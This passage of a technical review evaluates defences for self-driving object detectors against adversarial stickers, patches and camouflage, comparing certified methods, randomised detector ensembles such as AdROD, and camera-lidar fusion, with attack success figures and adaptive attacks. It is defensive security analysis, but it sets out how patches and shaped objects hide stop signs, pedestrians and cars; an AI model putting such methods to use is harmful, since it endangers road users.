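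Suppose, for example, that an image is 620 by 620 pixels, with a line every 20 pixels, and a stop sign occupies pixels 200 to 400 in both directions. A sticker 60 pixels wide covers about 1% of the image. If it sits near the left edge of the sign, from pixel 210 to 270, ObjectSeeker can black out everything to the left of pixel 280, which removes the sticker and leaves 60% of the sign. If the detector recognises the sign from this part and draws a box of 120 by 200 pixels around it, the left side of the formula comes to 0.6 × 24,000 / 40,000, or 0.36, and the attacker cannot hide the sign with a sticker in that position, whatever it looks like.

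A sticker in the middle of the sign, from pixel 270 to 330 in both directions, is much harder to handle. Any single mask that removes it leaves at most a strip 60 pixels wide, or 30% of the sign. If the detector can't recognise a stop sign from any of the four possible strips, this position can't be certified, and therefore neither can the whole sign.

### Certified recall far from the object and on it

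Certified recall is the share of all objects in a test set for which the proof holds. The table compares ObjectSeeker with the earlier DetectorGuard, both built on the YOLOR detector and evaluated against a square patch covering 1% of the image. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image's width and height away from the object, "on" means it overlaps the object's box, and "near" covers the positions in between. VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and KITTI contains pictures taken from a moving car.

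| Images | Defence | Far | Near | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker loses very little accuracy on clean images, with AP50 on KITTI falling from 93.2 to 92.9. Its certified recall for distant patches is impressive, but a sticker on a stop sign or a car belongs in the last column, where the proof covers about one in ten objects in the driving images. That figure includes no stop signs, because KITTI's labels cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

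The definition of a detection is also so loose that, as Xiang and colleagues point out, a box around the entire image would satisfy it, and a car can't plan its braking from such a box. When they required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, certified recall on VOC was 48.3%, and they could certify this only for patches far from the object.

A patch that always covers 1% of the image is also a poor model of a real sticker, which shrinks with the sign as the distance grows. In a 640 by 640 image, such a patch is 64 pixels wide. The stop sign from the earlier example is 150 pixels wide at 5 metres, so the patch covers about 18% of its box, close to the size of the SIB stickers. At 25 metres the sign is 30 pixels wide. The patch in the proof can then cover it completely, which makes a certificate impossible, while a real sticker would still cover only 18%. The certified figures therefore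 understate robustness to small stickers on distant signs. ObjectSeeker might still perform poorly in these cases, since at most two vertical lines would cross a sign that small.

Another assumption is that the image contains only one patch. The RP2 team hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 with two stickers, and a single straight cut may not remove both stickers without removing most of the sign. Xiang and colleagues tried combining pairs of masks against two patches of half the size. On 200 VOC images, certified recall fell to 5.1% for patches on the object.

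ObjectSeeker is also slow because it runs the detector 121 times per image. Wu and colleagues measured a small YOLO at 67 frames per second on an embedded computer. At that speed, 121 runs would take 1.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second by drawing only 10 lines in each direction, shrinking the images and using eight graphics cards.

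### An alarm instead of a box

Xiang and Mittal (2021) had earlier proved a weaker guarantee for *DetectorGuard*, which either detects part of a certified object or raises an alarm. DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. If the second network finds a cluster of object-like regions that no box from the detector accounts for, DetectorGuard treats this as a sign of a hidden object and raises the alarm.

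The proof depends on the second network's narrow view. Each of its features sees a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a few of them. With a patch $p$ pixels wide, a field of view $r$ pixels wide and a step of $s$ pixels between features, the patch reaches at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch and a step of 8 pixels, that is 8 by 8 features out of 48 by 48. The network also cuts off negative scores at zero, so the attacker can erase the evidence from those 64 features but cannot use them to cancel evidence from elsewhere. Xiang and Mittal certify an object by setting all the affected scores to zero and checking whether enough evidence remains to raise the alarm.

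An alarm is less useful to a car than a bounding box because it does not identify the hidden object. DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean KITTI images with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. In the later comparison with YOLOR the rate was 0.2%, which would still mean a false alarm about every 17 seconds at 30 frames per second if errors were independent from frame to frame. Xiang and Mittal suggest handing control to the driver after an alarm, but few drivers would tolerate having to take over several times a minute.

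### Proofs and whole-surface textures

The proofs for ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard both assume that the patch leaves enough of the object untouched, and a whole-surface texture breaks that assumption. Any ObjectSeeker mask that removes a poster covering a stop sign removes the sign too. On a painted car, masking everything above a horizontal line just below the bodywork would leave the lower part of the tyres and the shadow, and few detectors would recognise a car from those. In DetectorGuard, the texture affects nearly every feature computed from the car's pixels.

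Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the entire object, arguing that not even a person could detect an invisible object. This is reasonable for a board held in front of a car but not for camouflage, since people can easily see a car in strange colours. Their proof allows for any image inside the patch, including a perfect picture of the empty road behind the car, but paint on curved panels can't reproduce that picture from every viewpoint. A proof for textures would need to use this limit, and neither method does.

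Median smoothing avoids the assumption about area. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, run the detector on 2,000 copies of an image, each with different random noise, and take the median of each box coordinate. They prove that an attack whose total size is below $\epsilon$ can move the median only within certain percentiles of the values from the clean image:

$$\underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

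where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With their values of 0.36 for $\epsilon$ and 0.25 for $\sigma$, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the left edge of a car falls between pixels 300 and 320 in the middle 85% of the noisy copies, no attack of the permitted size can move the median edge out of that range.

The attack may change every pixel of a car, but only very slightly. Its size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the changes are spread evenly over a sticker of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour channels, a limit of 0.36 allows each value to change by 0.002, or about half a step on the 256-level scale. No visible sticker or paint stays within that limit. Even against changes this small, certified AP50 was only 4.2 on COCO. The noise also lowered clean AP50 from 48.7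 to 32.0.

The proofs for ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard cover strong changes to a small area, while the proof for median smoothing covers tiny changes to a large area. Vehicle camouflage makes strong changes to a large area, so none of these proofs covers it.

### Lower and upper limits on robustness

A detector's worst-case performance lies between the level guaranteed by a proof and the level measured under an adaptive attack. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their own smoothed detector, recall fell by only 1.1%, although they could certify very little of its performance. The attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and five random samples for each gradient. A stronger attack might reduce performance further, but not below the certified level if it stays within the permitted size.

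Attack tests give only an upper limit on the robustness of a cleaner such as LGS, and any new attack can lower that limit, so it is misleading to rank certified and uncertified defences by the same attack. Zheng and colleagues did so with T-SEA, a strong patch computed on the undefended detector. With YOLOv3, NutNet scored 87.4, LGS 78.4, ObjectSeeker 69.2 and DetectorGuard 68.5. LGS ranks above ObjectSeeker here even though an attacker can get past LGS by making the pattern smoother. An ObjectSeeker certificate holds whatever pattern the attacker uses.

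The certificates apply only to particular objects in particular labelled images. Certification needs the object's true bounding box, so a car approaching a sign can't check whether the proof holds for what its camera is recording. The 10.3% on KITTI is an average over stored images, and the figure could be lower at night or in rain. It could also underestimate protection against real stickers, because the proof covers attackers who can use colours that no printer can produce and choose the most damaging position in each image.

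No certificate guarantees a minimum level of robustness for a car painted all over. If results on adversarial clothing carry over to cars, the upper limit on the robustness of patch defences is already close to zero.

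## Outdoor drive tests of randomised detector ensembles

An attacker can plan around a cleaning step or a hardened detector because it works the same way every time. Randomised defences try to prevent this by changing the detector. If a car runs newly generated detectors on every camera frame, even an attacker who has copied its software doesn't know the exact weights that will process the image of a sticker. Security engineers call this a moving target defence. It depends on patterns made to fool one network often failing on another, as many did in the early stop-sign tests.

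AdROD, which Wu and colleagues presented in August 2026, applies randomised ensembles to camera detectors for driving. They tested it on stored images, on printed signs at two outdoor sites and in a simulated car, so the defence can be compared across these settings.

### Earlier defences that changed the network

The simplest randomised ensemble keeps a few networks and picks one at random for each image. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that with only three to six candidates, an attacker can look for a pattern that fools them all. Its defence instead trains new networks on the vehicle's computer. *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports that retraining 20 small traffic-sign classifiers this way took 45 minutes, so a car could do it only while parked.

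Sardino replaces retraining with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. From each new set of random numbers, it produces a different classifier in about 0.1 milliseconds, fast enough to renew the whole ensemble for every frame. *HyperGAN* (2019) had already generated networks in this way. Images that fooled one of its networks also fooled 50% to 70% of a larger group of them.

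Attacks on Sardino succeeded 52% of the time when the attacker had the exact ensemble in use. When the attacker had only the training data, Sardino stopped between 88% and 98% of attacks, with false alarms on about 2% of clean images. But Song and colleagues assumed that a human operator would correctly classify every sign on which the networks disagreed, which is impractical in a moving car. They also tested Sardino on real roads and measured its speed and its response to ordinary detection errors, but not to attacks.

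Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, extended the method to lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. For cameras, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) had proposed using randomness differently, by countering adversarial patches with randomly patterned defensive patches.

### Building a detector from noise

A hypernetwork that generated every weight of YOLO-small, AdROD's main base detector, would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector. AdROD keeps the original weights and generates only a small correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a matrix $\Theta$ with $b$ rows and $a$ columns, the new weights are

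$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA ,$$

where $B$ has $b$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $a$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. With a rank of 4, a layer of 256 by 256 weights needs 2,048 generated numbers instead of 65,536. This cuts the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a rank of 32 but that higher ranks made the ensemble less robust, so they settled on 4.

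They trained the hypernetwork on clean images only, with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{det,k} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma_n^2 .$$

The first term is the average detection loss of the $K$ generated detectors. The second term penalises detectors that are too alike, using $\gamma_n$, which measures how strongly the weights of layer $n$ correlate between pairs of detectors. Raising $\beta$ made attacks less successful at first, but the benefit levelled off while accuracy fell sharply.

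AdROD therefore also changes the image that each detector receives, using the same noise:

1. It divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. It condenses the noise into 16 numbers and ranks them. The ranking gives the new order of the 16 red values in every block.
3. It shifts this order one way for the green values and the other way for the blue ones.
4. It runs the shuffled image through the detector generated from the same noise.

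During training, each generated detector learns to work with its own shuffle. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 pixels, but this is little evidence of security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a pattern that works for a moderate number of random choices often works for the rest too.

The shuffle also leaves the average colour of each block unchanged, so it breaks up fine detail in a sticker but hardly affects broad areas of colour. A smooth pattern should therefore survive it better than a detailed one. The shuffle probably also makes distant signs harder to recognise, because they span fewer blocks. In the earlier example, a stop sign is about 37 blocks wide at 5 metres but only seven or eight at 25 metres.

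### Two ways of using the ensemble

The simplest way to combine ten detectors is to keep every box that any of them finds. This recovers many hidden signs but also collects the false detections of all ten. AdROD-I, the version that runs all the time, uses disagreement between the detectors to distinguish hidden signs from false detections. A patch rarely suppresses every generated detector equally, whereas the detectors tend to give similar scores to a harmless false detection.

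Suppose five detectors give an attacked stop sign objectness scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, and a red shop sign scores between 0.28 and 0.34. The average is 0.23 for the stop sign and 0.31 for the shop sign, so no threshold on the average score would keep the stop sign and reject the shop sign. The variance does separate them, at 0.027 for the stop sign and 0.0004 for the shop sign.

AdROD-I accepts any box with a confidence of at least 0.5. Below that, it considers only the ten highest-variance candidates in the frame, which must still pass the usual threshold of 0.3. It then adds the boxes that the original detector found in the unshuffled image. Where both found the same object, it keeps the original detector's box, which is usually better placed.

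An attacker might exploit the limit of ten candidates by placing other patterns near the sign that cause more disagreement than the sign does, so that the sign is no longer in the top ten. Wu and colleagues did not test this. Allowing more candidates would make such an attack harder but would let in more false detections.

AdROD-II saves computing time by running only the original detector and a tracker until a tracked object vanishes abruptly. An object that recedes or passes behind something usually shrinks before it disappears. If a tracked object disappears without shrinking and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors and runs them one at a time until one finds the object where the tracker predicts it.

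A sign that the original detector never finds therefore never triggers the ensemble. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it difficult in practice to suppress detection continuously. However, Faster R-CNN almost never found the ShapeShifter signs in the parking-lot drives, so a tracker would have had nothing to follow. Wu and colleagues suggest running the ensemble periodically as a fallback.

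### What each part contributes and costs

To separate the two kinds of diversity, Wu and colleagues put the SysAdv patch on stop signs in stored images. The patch uses sign sizes taken from real driving. The table gives attack success rates when the ensemble keeps every box that any detector finds.

| Version | Attack success | mAP50 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO | 0.728 | 0.562 |
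| YOLO with shuffled images, no retraining | 0.834 | 0.132 |
| Generated detectors, no diversity | 0.705 | 0.562 |
| Different weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Different shuffles only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Different weights and shuffles | 0.195 | 0.424 |

Together, the two kinds of diversity lowered attack success by 0.51 compared with generated detectors that had neither, well above the 0.30 expected from the sum of their separate effects. Selecting boxes by disagreement then restored most of the lost accuracy. AdROD-I scored 0.541 on clean images with the same attack success rate of 0.195.

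The loss of speed is a bigger drawback. On the embedded computer, undefended YOLO ran at 67 frames per second, but AdROD-I with ten generated detectors ran at only 5.4. At that speed, a car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 2 metres between results. AdROD-II ran at almost full speed while the ensemble was idle and averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. On this computer, only AdROD-II meets the deadline of 100 milliseconds per frame that Wu and colleagues cite for driving.

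### Comparison on signs, people, traffic lights and cars

Wu and colleagues then compared AdROD-I with other defences on ten attacks, adding the patterns digitally to stored images. The ranges below cover four attacks on stop signs and two on each of the other objects.

| Defence | Stop signs | People | Traffic lights | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38–0.85 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.44–0.73 | 0.87–0.91 |
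| JPEG | 0.36–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.42–0.77 | 0.88–0.90 |
| LGS | 0.41–0.64 | 0.30–0.56 | 0.17–0.35 | 0.65–0.67 |
| SAC | 0.38–0.85 | 0.12–0.64 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.53–0.64 |
| Jedi | 0.48–0.79 | 0.33–0.59 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.87–0.88 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.29–0.76 | 0.34–0.52 | 0.29–0.51 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 0.09–0.19 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.50–0.61 |
| AdROD-I | 0.15–0.22 | 0.09–0.17 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.25–0.29 |

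Adversarial training on patched stop signs protected stop signs best against all four attacks, but left cars vulnerable in more than half of the frames. AdROD-I was slightly worse on stop signs and much better on cars, without training on any attack. SAC did best on traffic lights.

The comparison is not quite fair to adversarial training, because the adversarially trained detector was trained on attacks against only one class. PBCAT, which trains on every COCO class, might transfer better to cars, but Wu and colleagues did not include it. The attacks were also computed on undefended YOLO, so every defence in the table was tested only against transferred attacks.

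AdROD-I reduced the success of the smooth version of SysAdv by 59%, from 0.375 to 0.153, compared with 73% to 74% for the other three stop-sign attacks. This smaller reduction fits the idea that smooth patterns survive the shuffle better, although the smooth patch was a weak attack to begin with.

The car results come from 218 frames with patches that covered only part of the vehicle, so they provide little evidence about full camouflage. Wu and colleagues came closer to it when they laid semi-transparent patterns over the entire stop sign. AdROD outperformed the other defences up to an opacity of 30%, but every detector did badly at higher opacities. Paint is fully opaque, so this test gives little reason to expect AdROD to detect a car painted all over.

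### Printed signs at two outdoor sites

In the main outdoor test, Wu and colleagues attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on undefended YOLO from 20 to 12 metres. It succeeded in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, in all frames from 8 to 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres.

The second site was part of a vehicle security challenge, where a third party drove its own car towards the sign at 20 km/h and recorded the approach with its own camera at 10 frames per second. The camera's wide field of view made the sign look smaller, so Wu and colleagues prepared patches for two image resolutions. They received the recordings afterwards and ran AdROD on them.

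| Test | Undefended YOLO | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private road, average | about 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| Third-party car, high-resolution patch | 0.759 | 0.310 | 0.345 |
| Third-party car, low-resolution patch | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.344 |

The 0.45 is an estimate that gives every metre of the approach equal weight.

On the private road, the patch had no effect for the first 8 metres. Including those frames lowers AdROD's average, which explains part of the gap. But even if all of AdROD-I's failures fell in the last 11 metres, the attack success rate there would be only about 0.04. AdROD-I prevented roughly 94% of the successful attacks on the private road, compared with 59% and 70% on the third-party recordings.

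The third-party test was very small. Its rates match 22, 9 and 10 successes in 29 frames for one patch, and 23, 7 and 11 in 32 frames for the other. Each set of frames covers about three seconds of driving at that speed. If the frames were independent, 9 successes in 29 would be compatible with a true rate between 17% and 49%. Consecutive frames are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, a true rate of 2.5% would be very unlikely to produce 7 or 9 successes.

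The smaller sign is a plausible cause, because shuffling blocks of 4 by 4 pixels removes proportionally more detail from a small object. In some frames, the sign may also be too small for the detector to find even without a patch. Filming a sign without a patch from the same car would have helped distinguish these explanations. The low frame rate also affects AdROD-II, since waiting for three missed frames takes 0.3 seconds at 10 frames per second.

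Tuning may also have contributed to the gap, because Wu and colleagues chose the three-frame wait using the private-road test. This choice alone cannot explain much of the gap, since the attack success rate was 0.033 with a one-frame wait and 0.079 with a five-frame wait. But it means the private road was not a fully independent test of AdROD-II.

Other results from the same group also vary with the setting. *Demo Abstract* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, May 2025) presented an earlier version, PaSED, which found an attacked stop sign in 98% of frames outdoors and 92% indoors. The indoor test covered only 1 to 12 metres, so it had no long stretch where the patch was likely to be harmless. The lidar defence did better in a third-party challenge, where it recovered the hidden car at all 6 positions, than in the team's own test, where it did so at 8 of 11. With so few positions, chance could explain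 the difference.

AdROD also worked with Faster R-CNN on the private road. AdROD-I lowered attack success from 0.635 to about 0.09 with two to four generated detectors, and AdROD-II reached 0.071 with four. However, AdROD-I lowered mAP50 on clean images from 0.252 to about 0.222, a larger proportional loss than with YOLO.

### Simulated stops at 20 to 40 km/h

A 31% miss rate could be harmless or serious, depending on when the misses occur. If they are scattered, a car will soon confirm the sign from the frames in between. If nine occur in a row at 10 frames per second, a car at 20 km/h travels 5 metres without detecting the sign.

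Wu and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator. The car started braking after detecting the stop sign in at least three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. It slowed to 5 km/h and then tried to stop before the line. Without an attack, the undefended car and both versions of AdROD stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h.

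With a SysAdv patch on the sign, the undefended car's results worsened rapidly as speed increased. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one because the car detected the sign in too few frames to establish a track before the patch took effect.

Wu and colleagues also adjusted the patch's brightness towards that of its surroundings, which weakened the attack. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops with a 60% adjustment and more than 10% with a full one. With either version of AdROD, the car stopped every time in these weaker attacks.

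The simulated car normally processed 20 images per second, almost four times as many as AdROD-I managed on the embedded computer. Wu and colleagues repeated the test at rates as low as 5 detections per second. AdROD-I still missed no stops at 40 km/h, while AdROD-II missed more at 5 to 10 detections per second. A slow computer also delivers each result late, but Wu and colleagues describe lowering only the detection rate, so AdROD-I's braking distances could be longer on real hardware than in the simulation.

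The simulation is evidence that AdROD helps against an ordinary SysAdv patch at low speeds. It did not include the high failure rates from the third-party recordings or the patches that Wu and colleagues computed specifically against AdROD.

### Attacks computed against the generator

Wu and colleagues tested those adaptive patches on stop signs in stored images. The best-informed attacker knew everything except the random numbers in use. At each step, the attack averaged the hiding loss over the original YOLO and a set of surrogate detectors, either old ones that AdROD had generated or new ones from the copied generator. Shuffling only rearranges pixels, so the attack can compute exact gradients through it.

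The last column of the table divides AdROD-I's attack success rate by that of undefended YOLO.

| What the attacker has | Surrogates | Undefended YOLO | AdROD-I | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLO only | – | 0.728 | 0.195 | 0.27 |
| Old generated detectors | 2 | 0.625 | 0.241 | 0.39 |
| Old generated detectors | 10 | 0.326 | 0.184 | 0.56 |
| Generator | 2 | 0.621 | 0.257 | 0.41 |
| Generator | 10 | 0.222 | 0.153 | 0.69 |
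| Both | 2 | 0.628 | 0.245 | 0.39 |
| Both | 10 | 0.234 | 0.169 | 0.72 |

The highest attack success rate against AdROD-I was 0.257, only moderately above the 0.195 achieved by an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust because an attacker struggles to find one patch that hides the sign from many different detectors.

These attacks may not have been as strong as they could be. With ten surrogates, an attacker with access to the generator did worse than one without it, even though the attacker with access could have used the ordinary patch. The success rate against undefended YOLO also fell from 0.62 to 0.22, even though YOLO was part of the loss. If the loss weighted every detector equally, YOLO's share fell from a third to an eleventh, which may explain some of the drop.

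That drop limits how often the attack could succeed against AdROD-I, which adds the original YOLO's boxes to its output. A patch can therefore rarely hide a sign from AdROD-I without also hiding it from YOLO. The ratio, which roughly measures how often a patch that beat YOLO also beat the full defence, rose from 0.27 to about 0.7. This suggests that the adaptive patches had become much better at fooling the ensemble but were too weak against the original YOLO. An attack that gave YOLO more weight might reach a success rate far above 0.257.

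A less worrying explanation is that both detectors fail on some signs even without a patch. If they did so in about 15% of images, a nearly useless patch would produce similar ratios. The failure rate on the same images without a patch would help distinguish the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues do not report it with these results.

Work on other detectors suggests that more surrogates should help an attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that patches computed on three detectors were stronger than those computed on two, but needed much more computation. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attacker who could also query the target hid objects from one detector in 81% of images with two surrogates and in all images with five. The way surrogates are combined also matters. *Rethinking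 Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that, for patches against eight detectors, a better optimiser beat plain averaging of the losses by 20% on average.

As expected, attacks in the lidar study succeeded more often when the attacker had the generator as well as the original detector. Success rose from 5% to 14% of frames for attacks that placed objects to hide a car, and from 4% to 24% for attacks that created a false car with laser pulses. The study used a different sensor and different attacks, but it shows that knowledge of a generator can be useful to an attacker.

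Wu and colleagues also tried to defeat AdROD-I's selection rule by penalising disagreement between the surrogates:

$$L = L_{hide} + \alpha_{dis} \, \mathrm{Var}(o_1, \ldots, o_S),$$

where $o_i$ is the objectness that surrogate $i$ gives the sign. Every setting of $\alpha_{dis}$ above zero made the attack less successful. They attribute this to a conflict between hiding the sign and making the detectors agree. But a patch that pushed every objectness score close to zero would achieve both, so the conflict may lie more in the optimisation than in the aims themselves.

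Random defences have looked strong under weak attacks before. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested an image classifier that applied random changes such as blurring and rotation. Its accuracy was 71% under the standard attack, which averages over the randomness, but fell to 6% when the attack used a better loss and optimiser. On a second set of smaller images, the stronger attack reduced accuracy only from 34% to 30%.

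*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends first attacking a randomised defence with its randomness fixed. If the attack fails even then, it probably isn't working. The paper also recommends doubling the number of optimisation steps to check that the attack's success rate has stopped rising. Wu and colleagues report neither check for AdROD.

### Whether the randomness itself helps

AdROD's ablation compares different kinds of diversity, but it doesn't compare random detectors with fixed ones. Ten fixed detectors, each with its own shuffle, might do as well as random ones against an attacker who doesn't have them.

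In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared three randomised defences for image classifiers with versions that reused the same random numbers for every image. Two of the defences remained about as robust. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between just three noise patterns restored it. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness came mainly from combining or cleaning noisy copies, not from unpredictability. Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is used in a principled way.

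The lidar study provides some contrary evidence. Attacks that Xu and colleagues computed against a fixed ensemble of four detectors succeeded in 45% to 56% of frames, while the strongest attacks against their generated ensemble succeeded in 7% to 24%. The fixed detectors were also trained differently, so randomness was not the only difference, but the result suggests that a fixed ensemble offers little protection once an attacker has a copy.

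Lucas and colleagues also describe a weakness that only random defences have. If a classifier is correct with probability $p$ on each attempt, it is correct on all of $N$ independent attempts with probability $p^N$, so an attacker can keep submitting the same image until it is misclassified. On the road, repetition can help either side. To erase a sign from a tracker, an attacker has to succeed in frame after frame, and each new set of detectors gives the car another chance to find the sign. But an attacker who leaves a sticker on a busy road gets another attempt with every passing car. If each car had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the sign, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 cars missed it.

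No independent group appears to have re-tested AdROD. Even in the third-party challenge, Wu and colleagues designed the patches and ran the defence themselves, and they tested their adaptive patches only on stored images.

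## Tests of cross-checks with lidar, maps, shape rules and motion

AdROD generates detectors with different weights, but they all receive images of the same painted surface. Other designs compare the camera detector's output with evidence that paint hardly affects, such as the distance to a surface, a sign's outline, its position on a stored map, or an object's motion. How much this helps depends largely on how the car combines the evidence.

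### Combining lidar with the camera

Lidar times the reflections of its laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves and measures speed well, but captures shape in less detail. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that stickers and paint change an object's colour but not its shape, so they barely affect the lidar points.

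Cross-checking with lidar helps much more with cars than with signs. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide returns about nine points across and four down at 25 metres. That is enough to show a small plate on a pole, but not to tell an octagon from a circle or to read the word STOP.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to combine the two sensors. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, and a rule merges the two sets of boxes. In data-level fusion, features from one sensor become extra input for the other. In feature-level fusion, which most recent models use, a single network combines intermediate features from both and produces one set of boxes.

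Decision-level fusion can keep every box that either the camera network or the lidar network finds. If camouflage hides a car from the camera network in 90% of frames and the lidar network independently misses it in 5%, the combined system misses it in 4.5%. But the system also keeps both networks' false detections, and braking for all of them would make the ride unpleasant and possibly dangerous. If engineers instead require both networks to agree, the system misses the car whenever the camera network does.

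Feature-level fusion has a less obvious weakness. In a very simplified version, the network adds up evidence from the camera, $z_C$, and the lidar, $z_L$:

$$s = w_C z_C + w_L z_L .$$

It reports a car if $s$ is above zero. For example, the camera might normally contribute 2 and the lidar 3. A pattern that pushes the camera's contribution down to −4 makes the total −1, so the car goes unreported although the lidar evidence hasn't changed. A covered lens would contribute 0, leaving a total of 3, and the car would still be reported. DetectorGuard prevents this cancellation by setting negative scores to zero, but fusion networks don't normally have such a limit.

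### Camera-only attacks on fusion models

Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-lidar models with full access to their weights, using 375 frames from nuScenes. They added patches to the camera images digitally and left the lidar data unchanged. One attack placed a patch on a target object to lower that object's detection score. The other placed a patch on the road to hide nearby objects. The last row of the table shows a camera-only model for comparison.

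| Model | Target's score, clean | Target's score, patch on target | Mean average precision, clean | Mean average precision, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
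| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

On average, a patch on the target lowered the fusion models' score by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156, compared with 90% for the camera-only model. Lidar gave little protection, even though the fusion models depend on it for most of their accuracy when not under attack. The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion models. Cheng and colleagues predicted this before computing any patches, by optimising a pattern over the whole image while penalising the area it covered. For the other models, the pattern shrank to cover only the objects, but for the BEVFusion models it also stayed on the road and the background.

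For the physical test, the team photographed people crossing a closed road, with and without a printed patch, and substituted these photographs for the front camera view in 30 nuScenes frames. The people stood where pedestrians had stood in the original scene, so the recorded lidar points still roughly fitted. The average pedestrian score was 0.673 in the original images, 0.672 in the new photographs without the patch and 0.217 with it. The close match between the first two figures suggests that the substitution itself had little effect on the score. But the lidar never recorded the patched scene, and no vehicle was moving.

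In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) separated the two sensors' contributions. They rendered an object about a metre across onto the roofs of cars in KITTI and optimised its shape, its colours or both. They attacked EPNet, which fuses camera and lidar features, and Frustum-PointNet, a cascade in which a camera detector proposes a box and the lidar network searches only the wedge of space behind it. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each model lost, counting a car as lost if the predicted box's overlap with the true 3D box was 0.7 or less.

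| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Attack on lidar only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Attack on camera only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Attack on both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The grey sphere serves as a control and shows that any strange object on the roof upsets the cascade, probably often by distorting the box without hiding the car. With EPNet, however, colouring the sphere raised the loss from 5.5% to 48.6%, although the car's bodywork was untouched. Abdelfattah and colleagues compare EPNet with a similar lidar-only model and conclude that image features made EPNet more accurate but much more vulnerable to attacks on the image.

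Both studies used stored data and models published between 2018 and 2023, and neither tested a car painted all over. They are good evidence that fusion does not automatically protect a detector, but weak evidence about the failure rate of a current self-driving car.

### Objects shaped to evade both sensors

An attacker has to fool both networks to defeat decision-level fusion that keeps every box. Cao and colleagues did this by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar points. They started from a 3D model of a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car and moved points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. They used gradients passed through simulations of both sensors to find the shape changes that would lower detection most.

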